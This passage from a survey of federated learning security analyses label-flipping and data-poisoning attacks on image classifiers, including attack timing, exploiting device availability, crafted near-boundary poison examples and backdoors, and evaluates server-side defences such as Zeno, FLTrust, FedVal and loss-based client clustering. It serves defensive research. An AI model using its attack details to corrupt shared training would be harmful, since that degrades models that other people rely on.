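| Malicious clients | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost on dogs | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

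The last figure is the whole of the model's original accuracy on dogs.

Part of the reason may be that even a clean model is unsure about some pictures. Suppose it would give a picture the probability $d$ of being a dog and $1-d$ of being a cat. If the attackers relabel a share $r$ of the dogs as cats, the probability of the label "dog" for such a picture falls to $d(1-r)$. The prediction switches when this drops below one half, which happens when

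$$r>1-\frac{1}{2d}$$

For a picture that is certainly a dog ($d=1$), the switch comes at 50%. It comes at 37.5% when $d=0.8$ and at about 17% when $d=0.6$. The damage builds up gradually because the switch comes earlier for more ambiguous pictures.

This calculation doesn't explain every result. With 40% of dogs relabelled, any image to which the clean model gives more than an 83% probability of being a dog should still be classified as one, but none was. The attack should also do the most damage to pairs of classes that are easily confused. The clean model mistook dogs for cats more than twelve times as often as it mistook airplanes for birds. Yet relabelling airplanes as birds caused a drop of 10.2 points with 10% of clients malicious and 73 points with 40%, slightly more than the same attack on dogs.

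The random choice of clients may also have played a part. Each round used five of the 50 clients, so with 20 malicious clients, most of the five would have been malicious in about 31% of rounds. But the 0% accuracy on dogs is an average over ten runs, so the model must also have failed to recognize dogs after rounds in which most of the chosen clients were honest.

Rahman and colleagues' results with IID data rule out both of these explanations. Every client took part in every round, and the attackers swapped labels in both directions within each pair of classes, so uncertain pictures got no extra push towards either class. With 40% of clients malicious, 40% of the labels in every class were false, and the pooled loss would still favour the true class everywhere. Plain averaging nevertheless reached only 42.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the model labelled about half of the digits correctly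 and gave another 49.2% the label that the attackers wanted.

Moderate skew made little difference to these results. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, accuracy was 74.3% with 10% of clients malicious, 61.0% with 30% and 44.2% with 40%, so most of the damage came at the higher shares. Skew makes the share of relabelled examples vary by class. In such a split, if 8 of 20 clients were malicious, they would by chance hold more than half of the examples in about two of the ten classes. That could add to the damage, but it can't explain why accuracy also collapsed with IID data.

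Repeated local training may explain this, but none of these experiments tests that explanation. The pooled-loss argument is exact only if each client takes a single step between averages. In the IID runs on CIFAR-10, each client held 2,500 images and made three passes over them in batches of 32, which is about 235 steps. In that time, a malicious client's network can switch from predicting the true labels to predicting the swapped ones.

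For a linear model, averaging such clients' models would weaken the correct prediction without reversing it. If the true label is ahead by 1 in the honest clients' models and behind by 1 in the malicious clients' models, it is still ahead by $0.6-0.4=0.2$ in the average. But averaging the weights of deep networks doesn't generally average their predictions, so this small lead could easily disappear.

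The *Zeno* experiment offers some support for the idea that the number of local steps matters. In that experiment, each worker sent the gradient of only one batch, and plain averaging withstood the same share of fully flipped labels. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so settling the question would take a test that varied only the number of local steps.

The one-half limit applies to a confident model in which only the last layer is still learning. A network that is training all its layers can stop recognizing a class well before the attackers' share reaches one half, so one half is not a safe limit.

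### A ceiling on the loss of global accuracy

If a label flip harms only the source class, global accuracy can fall by at most $\pi_s a_s$, where $\pi_s$ is the source class's share of the test set and $a_s$ is the model's accuracy on that class before the attack.

The sketch recogniser comes very close to this ceiling. Circles made up 500 of the 5,000 test images. With all ten clients malicious, the model classified 489 circles as donuts, or 9.78 points of global accuracy. The unpoisoned model had already mistaken three circles for donuts, so the attack accounts for about 486 of these errors, or 9.72 points. Global accuracy actually fell by 9.70 points, a difference of one image.

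A user who relied on the model to find donuts would notice the errors, even though a global accuracy of 87.9% may not look alarming. The test set also contained about 500 real donuts, so roughly half of the drawings that the model labeled as donuts were circles.

In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, new errors on dogs could lower global accuracy by at most 6.9 points, because dogs made up a tenth of the test set and the model classified 69.2% of them correctly without the attack. With 40% of clients malicious, the model misclassified all of those dogs, but global accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the other classes must have gained 3.0 points. Most of that gain probably came from cats, since a model that predicts "cat" more often also gets more cats right. If all of it did, accuracy on cats rose by about 30 points.

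Tolpegin and colleagues measured this effect in a milder attack. Accuracy on dogs fell by 6.1 points and accuracy on cats rose by 3.0, while the other eight classes together changed by only 0.17 points. Global accuracy would therefore fall by about 0.3 points.

A loss of this size is easy to miss, especially under label skew. When the data were strongly skewed, accuracy fluctuated by several points from round to round, so Rahman and colleagues averaged their results over the last ten rounds. With such fluctuations, completely losing one of ten classes might look like an ordinary bad round.

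### Timing and availability

Flipped labels do the most damage near the end of training. Tolpegin and colleagues trained for 200 rounds and let malicious clients take part either only before round 75 or only from round 75 on. Early attacks lowered source-class accuracy while they lasted, but the model recovered and finished about as accurate as one trained without an attack. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, recovery took another 50 to 100 rounds.

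This recovery is consistent with the gradient formula. A model that classifies foxes as dogs has large residuals on correctly labelled foxes, so honest clients' updates strongly correct it once the attackers are gone. A detector that needs many rounds of evidence can therefore still save the model if it excludes the attackers well before training ends.

During late attacks, source-class accuracy varied with the number of malicious clients in each round. It could drop by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more of them than the round before, and recover by as much when their number fell again. If the last round included at least one malicious client, final source-class accuracy was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. When coats were relabelled as shirts, final accuracy on coats was 51.5% with at least one malicious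 client in the last round and 89.6% with none.

An attacker may be able to influence which devices take part in training. Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day, and an attacker could keep its own devices ready at those times. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each place in a late round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, the source class could lose more than 20 points. With fewer malicious clients, higher availability made little difference, because one or two devices can't fill the five places in a round.

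Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attack timing across eight types of model. They trained each one on MNIST for ten rounds, with 25% of the clients moving labels up by one. The attackers were active in every round, in the middle 30% of rounds or in the last 30%. These are the accuracies for five of the models:

| Model | No attack | Every round | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
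|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.5% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 75.6% |
| Logistic regression | 86.8% | 61.9% | 85.3% | 74.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 85.3% | 79.8% | 84.4% | 74.0% |
| Simple layered network | 94.6% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

Attacks in the middle rounds did little lasting damage to these models, which agrees with the earlier results. Attacks in the last rounds did more, but how much depended heavily on the model. The LSTM barely changed, while the convolutional network lost almost 19 points. The convolutional network also lost more from three late rounds of poisoning than from ten rounds, whereas logistic regression lost more from ten. Mapakshi and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

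Repeated local training can't be the only thing that determines how much harm flipped labels do. In their results, logistic regression and the convolutional network were badly damaged with one local pass per round, while a support vector classifier that made ten passes lost only about three points. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to refute the idea that repeated local training makes flipped labels more harmful.

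### Very few malicious clients

The largest losses above all came from attackers who controlled at least a tenth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in phone systems with thousands to billions of clients, a realistic attacker controls 0.1% or less. They tested such attackers against plain averaging, with the aim of lowering accuracy on all inputs:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
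|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data lowered accuracy by at most two points. Arbitrary updates from a tenth as many clients did much more harm. With existing robust aggregation rules, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than one point in most settings, even when 1% of the clients were malicious.

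The data-poisoning attack builds on label flipping. Adding more flipped examples raises a client's loss and lengthens its update, so the attacker adds as many as the server's rule allows. A server that weights clients by dataset size makes this easier. If malicious clients are 0.1% of the total and each claims 100 times the average amount of data, they get about 9% of the total weight.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against poisoned data, even without a sophisticated robust aggregation rule. A server can enforce such a limit by capping each client's weight. It would also have to limit the length of updates, since a client with more data takes more local steps.

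These results are reassuring about attacks on overall accuracy in large federations, but less so about attacks on a single class. If the 1.5 points lost on CIFAR-10 all came from one of its ten classes, accuracy on that class would have fallen by 15 points. Label skew also matters. In a phone keyboard, 0.1% of clients would need enormous datasets to relabel most examples of a common word, but they could do so much more easily for a word that hardly anyone else types.

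Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in federations of up to a hundred organisations, even against plain averaging. Rahman and colleagues did measure losses with 20 clients, but eight of those clients flipped every label. The finding by Shejwalkar and colleagues also may not apply to a federation as small as the three-client one in *BRFID*, where the client with false labels could easily have held most of the examples of some kind of intrusion.

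### What poisoned data could do in principle

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider arbitrary updates a less realistic threat than poisoned data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) reply that, under certain conditions, an attacker can achieve with poisoned data whatever it could achieve with arbitrary gradients.

Their theorem concerns *personalised* federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a model $\theta_n$ of its own and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

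$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n,\mathcal D_n)+\sum_n \mathcal R(\rho,\theta_n)$$

The first sum measures how well each user's model fits that user's dataset $\mathcal D_n$. The second penalizes each model's distance from the global model, for example with $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$. Ordinary federated learning, with one model for everyone, is essentially the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

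The proof turns an attack with false gradients into an attack with false data in two steps. Suppose ten honest users each learn a single parameter with the value 0 from a large dataset of their own, and an attacker wants the global parameter to be 1.

1. *From gradients to a model.* With the squared penalty, each honest user pulls the global parameter back from 1 with a gradient of $2\lambda$. To hold it there, the attacker has to send $-20\lambda$ in every round. A user whose own parameter was 11 would send exactly this gradient. The average of ten zeros and 11 is indeed 1.
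2. *From a model to data.* The attacker labels a large number of inputs as a model with the parameter 11 would. Ordinary training on this dataset then gives it a parameter close to 11, and it can follow the protocol from there.

The second step requires that a user with enough data recovers the model that generated that data, no matter what the other users send. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this *local PAC\* learning* and prove it for linear and logistic regression. The theorem also requires a convex loss, a constant learning rate and an attack whose gradients converge to a fixed value.

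In a test on MNIST, ten honest users held 6,000 digits each, and one attacker tried to make the global model label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 examples, equal to 3.3% of the honest users' total. By contrast, relabelling 21.4% of the circles had no effect on the sketch recogniser.

Much of the difference comes from the attacker's examples. They were artificial images, not relabelled digits, and the attacker designed them to lie near the boundaries between classes, where each label has the most influence. Some of their pixel values fell outside the valid range. The attack also worked with only valid pixel values, but needed far more data. In linear regression, a single example can be enough, but its input has to grow with the number of users and its label with the square of that number.

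A client that only flips labels has none of these options, because it keeps its own inputs and must choose labels from a fixed list of classes. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that labelling enough random inputs would also work in principle, but the number needed could be impractically large, especially when there are many active users.

Deep networks don't generally meet the theorem's conditions. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the data don't determine a unique model. The theorem applies to the last layer if the earlier layers are fixed, as they were in the sketch recogniser. Even then, the efficient version of the attack needs inputs that produce chosen feature vectors, and ordinary drawings of circles are unlikely to produce them.

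A user's pull on the global model also depends on the penalty. The squared penalty puts no limit on that pull. If the penalty is the plain distance $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert$, no user can send a gradient longer than $\lambda$. The gradient attack failed with this penalty in the MNIST test.

The theorem implies that known limits on defences also apply to poisoned data. If $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no method can guarantee that the global model stays closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between two honest users' models. For two malicious users out of ten, that is a quarter of the distance. So the more honest users' models differ, the further an attacker who can choose its whole dataset may be able to move the global model from the honest average.

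Boudou and colleagues object that the equivalence covers only plain averaging. Under a robust rule, arbitrary updates can do more harm than poisoned data to the model's performance on unseen examples. They proved this gap only for cases where at least a third of the clients are malicious, but in their simulation with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more harm at every number of malicious clients from one to seven. It is still an open question whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third are malicious.

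The upper bound on the harm assumes that poisoned clients can choose any dataset, so it covers flipped labels, but its worst case may need inputs that a label flipper doesn't have. The bound that Peng and colleagues derived for false labels alone fits that attacker more closely.

To make use of the gap between the two threats, Boudou and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic proofs that let a client prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. A client could prove that its inputs lie in the valid range and that its update comes from a dataset it committed to in advance. This would rule out arbitrary updates and artificial digits with impossible pixel values. But a client that relabelled its foxes before committing to the dataset would still pass these checks.

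## Testing updates on data held by the server

A poisoned update can be close to the honest ones and still make the model worse at recognising foxes. A server that has some correctly labelled pictures of its own can check for this directly by testing updates on them. Unlike outlier detection, this test doesn't rely on honest clients resembling one another, as long as the server's pictures resemble the clients' pictures.

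### From rejected emails to rejected clients

The idea comes from spam filtering. A filter that learns from incoming mail can learn from messages that an attacker wrote to spoil it. *Reject on Negative Impact* measures how training on each message changes the filter's error rate, and leaves out messages that raise it a lot.

A federated server never sees the clients' training examples, so it can't test them individually. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) therefore test whole client models. For each client, the server computes the next shared model once with that client's model (A) and once without it (B), then tests both versions on a small validation set. *Error-rate-based rejection* compares their error rates, $E_A-E_B$, and *loss-based rejection* compares their losses, $L_A-L_B$. The server removes the $c$ clients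 with the largest differences, where $c$ is an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, and aggregates the remaining models.

They tried both rules on MNIST with 100 validation examples and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers sent crafted updates, not updates from flipped labels, so the results bear on the tests more than on label flipping. These are the shared model's error rates:

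| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-rate rejection | Loss rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Loss was usually a better measure than error rate, probably because it changes whenever a predicted probability does. On 100 examples, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 will rarely change any prediction. Many clients then tie at zero change, and the server has to choose among them more or less at random.

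Neither test protected Krum from the attack. Krum adopts a single client's model, and the malicious models in this attack lie close together. If the server leaves one out, Krum can pick a near copy, so no single client seems to do much harm. In some cases the defence made matters worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest models.

In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) object to removing a fixed number of clients each round. Their CIFAR-10 experiments have 40 clients, ten of which take part in each round. If 8 of the 40 are malicious, a round includes two malicious clients on average, but four or more about 9% of the time. They set loss-based rejection to remove four clients per round. That is enough for almost every round, but in a typical round it also removes two honest clients. Under label skew, the same clients with unusual data could be removed every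 time they take part.

### Zeno

Zeno, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests each update on its own instead of leaving clients out one at a time. Its score for a gradient $u$ is

$$f_r(x)-f_r(x-\gamma u)-\rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the current model, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $f_r$ the average loss on a few labelled examples. The first two terms give the drop in loss if the server applied this update alone. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises long updates, which do more damage if they turn out to be wrong. In each round:

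1. The server sends out the model and waits until all $m$ gradients have arrived.
2. It draws fresh examples for $f_r$. A client that has already sent its gradient can't tailor it to them.
3. It scores every gradient, discards the $b$ lowest and averages the rest. The number $b$ must be at least the number of faulty clients.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, some of which flipped all their labels. The server used only four examples per round. With 8 faulty workers and IID data, Zeno did about as well as Krum. With 12 faulty workers, a majority, it did much better than Krum, the median or the plain average. When each worker trained on a different part of the data, the faulty gradients were harder to identify. Zeno still made reasonable progress, but the other rules did much worse, especially Krum.

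The server in these experiments had access to the entire training set. That is realistic when a coordinator sends the data to volunteers' computers, but a federated server would have to find examples elsewhere.

According to the paper's theory, even a single example per round is enough, and one example did work in a run with 8 faulty workers. The proof isn't convincing on this point, because it treats the examples as independent of the updates the server keeps, even though the server uses those examples to choose the updates. If the only example is a fox, an update that makes the model answer "fox" to every picture gets an excellent score. Four random examples are also few for detecting an attack on one of ten classes, since 66% of such draws contain no example of that class.

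The guarantee for workers with different data is weaker still. It limits the squared length of the true gradient to a sum that includes $4bG/m$, where $G$ is an upper limit on the mean squared length of honest gradients. The squared length of the true gradient is already at most $G$, so the guarantee adds no information once $b$ reaches a quarter of $m$. This happens with 8 or 12 faulty workers out of 20, so the evidence for Zeno under label skew comes from the experiments.

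### A trusted gradient in place of the crowd

For a small step, the loss falls at a nearly constant rate along the update, so

$$f_r(x)-f_r(x-\gamma u)\;\approx\;\gamma\,\langle\nabla f_r(x),u\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The vector $\nabla f_r(x)$ is the gradient the server would compute from its own examples. Apart from the length penalty, Zeno's score therefore measures how far a client's gradient goes in the direction of a trusted one.

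The formula for a client's score doesn't include any other client's gradient, so an honest client gets the same score whether one of its peers is malicious or all of them are. This kind of test can therefore work without an honest majority, although the server must still decide how many clients to drop.

Skew affects the score differently. In the invented round of seven clients described earlier, client 7 relabels half of its foxes as dogs, and Krum would have rejected client 6, which has mostly cats. Suppose the server holds equal numbers of foxes, dogs and cats and uses only the last layer's weights. All feature vectors have length 1, and those of different species are at right angles. The table gives each client's inner product with the server's gradient at two points in training. At the start, the model gives every class a probability of one third. Later, it recognises cats perfectly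 but still can't tell foxes from dogs.

| Client | Labels (fox / dog / cat) | Score at the start | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 30% / 20% / 50% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 30% / 30% / 40% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 7 (malicious) | 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

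At the start, the test identifies the attacker, client 7, which Krum couldn't do. All correctly labelled examples lower the loss by the same amount, so the honest clients get equal scores despite their different mixes, and only client 7 scores lower. Later, the model has already learned client 6's cats, so that client's gradient is very short and its score is the lowest. If the server drops one client at that point, it drops client 6 and keeps the attacker.

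The good result at the start also depends on foxes and dogs having very different features. If their feature vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, training on a fox labelled "dog" still lowers the server's loss, because it helps the model classify real dogs. Client 7 then scores 0.146, slightly more than the 0.142 of clients 1 and 4.

### FLTrust

The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. FLTrust keeps the cosine and ignores the lengths. In each round, the server trains the shared model on a small clean *root set*, with the same procedure that the clients use, and gets an update $\Delta_0$ of its own. It then computes

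$$s_k=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\sum_k s_k\,\tilde\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where $\tilde\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update rescaled to the length of $\Delta_0$. An update that points away from the server's gets no weight. FLTrust is therefore a geometric test with a trusted centre.

Ignoring length helps client 6 later in training, when its short gradient points in the same direction as the server's (a cosine of 1) and client 7's cosine is only 0.71. It hurts client 6 at the start, because most of client 6's gradient then concerns cats, which lowers its cosine to 0.71, below client 7's 0.86. At that stage, FLTrust would give client 7, the attacker, the higher trust score.

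Two sets of experiments with FLTrust give very different results. Perifanis and Pavlidis used it on their sketch recogniser with a root set of 1,000 drawings, 100 per class. Three malicious clients had relabelled 64% of all the circles as donuts. FLTrust reduced the attack success rate from 12.6% under FedAvg to 0.8% and restored global accuracy to its level without an attack. It gave no client a weight of zero, but it cut the combined weight of the three malicious clients from 34.3% to 19.0%. About four points of that cut came from no longer weighting clients by the size of their datasets.

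The pooled loss may explain why it was enough to reduce the weight of clients with relabelled circles only partly. If those circles count in proportion to their clients' new weight, their share of all circles falls from 64% to about 45%. A confident model should switch its prediction when that share falls below 50%. This calculation is rough because FLTrust also changes the length of every update.

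When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust gave no protection. The attack success rate ended at 97.8%, the same as under FedAvg, and passed 80% only two rounds later. FLTrust uses the server's update to set the clients' weights but doesn't add it to the average, so with no honest clients, the average contains only malicious updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis point out that they took the root set from the same source as their test images, which favours FLTrust, and that they ran each configuration only once.

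Rahman and colleagues had 8 of 20 clients swap all their labels on CIFAR-10 and gave FLTrust a root set of 100 images, ten per class:

| Data | FedAvg accuracy | FLTrust accuracy | Malicious clients with zero weight | Honest clients with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 42.1% | 63.1% | 79% | 50% |
| α = 1 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 92% | 44% |
| α = 0.1 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 58% | 53% |

At moderate skew (α = 1), FLTrust was far more accurate than FedAvg and also beat Multi-Krum, FLAME and LFighter. Under strong skew (α = 0.1), it excluded honest clients almost as often as malicious ones, and its accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with no defence. That gap is small compared with the standard deviations across runs (6.5 and 9.1 points), so the safer reading is that FLTrust brought no benefit there. With IID data, it was about ten points less accurate than Multi-Krum and LFighter, which suggests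 that twelve honest clients with similar data are a better reference than 100 images on a server.

The standard implementation of FLTrust rescales the running averages that this type of network stores, and at α = 1 it produced infinite or undefined losses in six rounds. A version that does not rescale them avoided these failures but reached only 57.8% at α = 1 and 37.8% at α = 0.1.

The larger root set may explain why FLTrust did so well on the sketches, but other differences could also explain it. The sketch recogniser started out 97.7% accurate, its clients trained 12,810 parameters instead of 11 million, and its attackers flipped only one class. Nobody has yet varied the size of the root set and the skew together while keeping everything else fixed.

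### Clustering clients by loss

A simpler test uses the loss of each client's model instead of gradients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) does this without assuming how many clients are malicious. The server computes one loss per client, divides the losses into a low and a high group with 2-means clustering (starting from the lowest and highest losses), and averages the models in the low group.

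They had 5 of 10 clients flip all their labels from round 15 of 50 onwards. These are average accuracies under attack:

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.8% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Median | 33.2% | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 43.1% | 49.8% |
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9% | 88.7% | 98.4% |
| Loss-based clustering, no attack | 67.0% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

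Multi-Krum matched the loss test on CIFAR-10 but failed on the other two datasets, probably because the malicious updates were more similar to each other than the honest ones were. With as many attackers as honest clients, an outlier detector has no honest majority to compare updates against. The loss test doesn't need one because it evaluates updates on data held by the server.

Kritharakis and colleagues support this with a short argument. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible gap between the loss on the server's data, $f_S$, and the true loss $f$. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest $f_S$, that model does at least as well on the server's data as the average honest model. Its true loss is therefore at most $2\delta$ above the average true loss of the honest models, whatever the attackers send. More server data makes $\delta$ smaller if the data come from the right distribution.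 If the server has studio photographs of foxes and the clients have blurry snapshots, $\delta$ stays large no matter how many photographs the server collects.

All these runs used IID data, and the server had plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, the split leaves about 5,000 images for the loss test, as many as each client had for training. The method could easily fail on skewed data, which Kritharakis and colleagues leave to future work. After enough local training, the model of an honest client with only cat images may label everything "cat" and score 10% on a balanced test with ten classes. An attacker that has all ten classes and mislabels one can still send a model that gets the other nine right. The attacker would then rank much better on loss than the honest client.

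### How many examples the server needs

Suppose the server has 1,000 examples, 100 in each of ten classes, and the model normally gets 80% of every class right. Its accuracy on foxes then drops to 70%. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ examples is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, the typical size of a chance deviation:

| Measure | Examples | Fall | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
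|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on foxes | 100 | 10 points | 4.0 points | 2.5 |
| Global accuracy | 1,000 | 1 point | 1.26 points | 0.8 |

The drop in fox accuracy would be hard to attribute to chance, but the drop in global accuracy looks like noise. The server would need about 10,000 examples for the drop in global accuracy to be equally clear.

These figures treat the normal accuracy of 80% as known. In practice, the server can run the old and new models on the same examples and count only the predictions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose the new model gets 12 foxes wrong that the old one got right, and 2 right that the old one got wrong. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the difference between the two counts would typically be about $\sqrt{14}\approx3.7$. The actual difference of 10 is 2.7 times that. If the other nine classes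 add five changes in each direction, the result for the whole set is $10/\sqrt{24}$, or 2.0 standard errors instead of 0.8. This comparison is more sensitive because examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise.

Checking classes separately creates many chances for a false alarm. With 20 clients and ten classes, the server makes 200 comparisons per round. About one of them will cross a threshold of 2.5 standard errors by chance, even if every client is honest. The server can set a higher threshold or wait for repeated alarms, but it will then react more slowly. A random set of examples may also contain too few foxes for a reliable test. If foxes are 1% of the data, 1,000 random examples include about ten, and a 10-point drop is again only 0.8 standard errors.

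Testing individual clients takes fewer examples than testing the shared model, because a client that trains on flipped labels damages its own model far more than the average of all clients' models. If an honest client's model recognises 80% of foxes, it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting two or fewer right out of ten. The model of a client that relabelled all its foxes may well get none right. Valadi and colleagues found that 75 examples in total were enough to stop clients that relabelled horses as deer on CIFAR-10, and they recommend about ten per class. However, the model of an honest client with no foxes in its training data may also get none right, so the test can mistake that client for an attacker.

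### Scoring each class

FedVal weights clients by their loss on each class instead of rejecting a fixed number. For client $d$, the score is

$$S_d=\sum_{k}\left[\max\!\left(1,\Bigl(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Bigr)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k-L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}+C s_1\right]$$

Here $L_{k,d}$ is the loss of the client's model on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the average of that loss over all clients, and $\bar L$ is the average over all classes. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how widely the losses vary, so that a lead over the other clients counts for more when their losses are close together. The constant $C s_1$ gives an average client a positive score. The server weights each update in proportion to its score when combining them.

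The factor with the exponent $s_2$ gives more weight to classes with high loss. If the loss on foxes is 1.5 times the average and $s_2=3$, a client's lead on foxes counts $1.5^3\approx3.4$ times as much as it would without this factor. A successful flip raises the loss on its source class, so it increases the penalty for the clients that caused it. The server tries several values of $s_2$ in each round and keeps the one that gives the lowest validation loss.

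When 10% or 20% of clients relabelled horses as deer, both FedVal and loss-based rejection stopped the attack almost completely. At 20%, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. Valadi and colleagues report that FedVal still worked when 80% of clients were malicious, but those clients sent crafted updates, which tend to do more obvious harm than flipped labels.

FedVal's main advantage may be that it learns rare classes better. In one CIFAR-10 experiment without attackers, 70% of clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero under most rules, including plain averaging, while FedVal learned them and loss-based rejection partly learned them. On a set of handwritten characters in which lowercase letters are scarce, FedVal raised accuracy on those letters from 32% to 53%. However, the clients that did have the two CIFAR-10 classes had balanced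 data, so their models would have done well on almost any validation test. The experiment doesn't show how FedVal would treat a client like number 6, which has many examples of one class and few of any other.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, use accuracy instead of loss. The server measures the shared model's accuracy on each class and subtracts it from 1 to get a risk for that class. A client's score is the sum of its own class accuracies, each multiplied by the risk. Their example has three classes:

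| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Mean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model's accuracy | 24% | 55% | 57% | | |
| Risk | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.43 | | |
| Client 1's accuracy | 71% | 82% | 65% | 72.7% | 1.19 |
| Client 4's accuracy | 41% | 80% | 97% | 72.7% | 1.09 |

Clients 1 and 4 have the same mean accuracy, but client 4 does badly on the class the shared model has trouble with. If the server keeps the clients with the highest scores, it picks client 1 before client 4. The server has to know roughly how many clients are malicious to decide how many to keep.

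In the main test, 5 of 20 clients relabelled fives as eights on MNIST. The data were strongly skewed, with 90% of each client's examples coming from its preferred classes:

| Rule | Global accuracy | Fives (source) | Eights (target) | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 65.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 65.7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 72.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
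| Honest Score | 88.3% | 66% | 87% | 88% |

With IID data and no attack, plain averaging got about 60% of fives right, so Honest Score seems to have removed the damage entirely. Under FLTrust, the malicious clients still had a tenth of the total weight at the end of training. Nobody attacked the nines, so the zeros in the last column must come largely from how these rules handle skew. Li and colleagues left plain averaging out of the skewed runs, so we can't use their results to separate the benefit of catching attackers from that of averaging many clients. The server also had a generous evaluation set, 5% of the size of the training data, or about 300 digits per class.

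They explain the method's success with an approximation. If honest and malicious clients are equally good at all the other classes, their scores differ by

$$\text{risk}(m)\times\bigl(\text{honest accuracy on }m-\text{malicious accuracy on }m\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the source class. The condition is reasonable when clients have similar data. Under skew, an honest client without any fives loses just as much of its score as an attacker, and a client whose best classes are already easy for the shared model gains very little from them. The gap also shrinks as the defence succeeds. Once the model gets 90% of fives right, the risk is 0.1, and a client that gets every five wrong loses only about 0.09 points. Attackers can then slip back in until the accuracy on fives drops again. In one Fashion-MNIST run, this happened just twice.

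Wrong labels in the server's data would do the most harm in the source class, where they could give attackers higher scores than honest clients. Mistakes in other classes affect all clients about equally if the clients' data are similar. Li and colleagues consider a corrupted evaluation set unrealistic because the server's owner assembles it with care. An attacker would find it hard to tamper with the set, but ordinary labelling mistakes and outdated examples seem much more likely.

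### Backdoors, cost and privacy

Tests on clean images can also miss a backdoor, however many images they use. When three of ten clients planted one in the sketch recogniser, the trigger worked on 21.9% of images, but accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 points. With 1,000 clean images, that drop is about 0.6 standard errors. FLTrust reduced the attack's success rate to 1.8% because it examines the direction of an update, not only the resulting predictions. When five clients were malicious, Perifanis and Pavlidis saw the backdoor's success rate still rising slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds.

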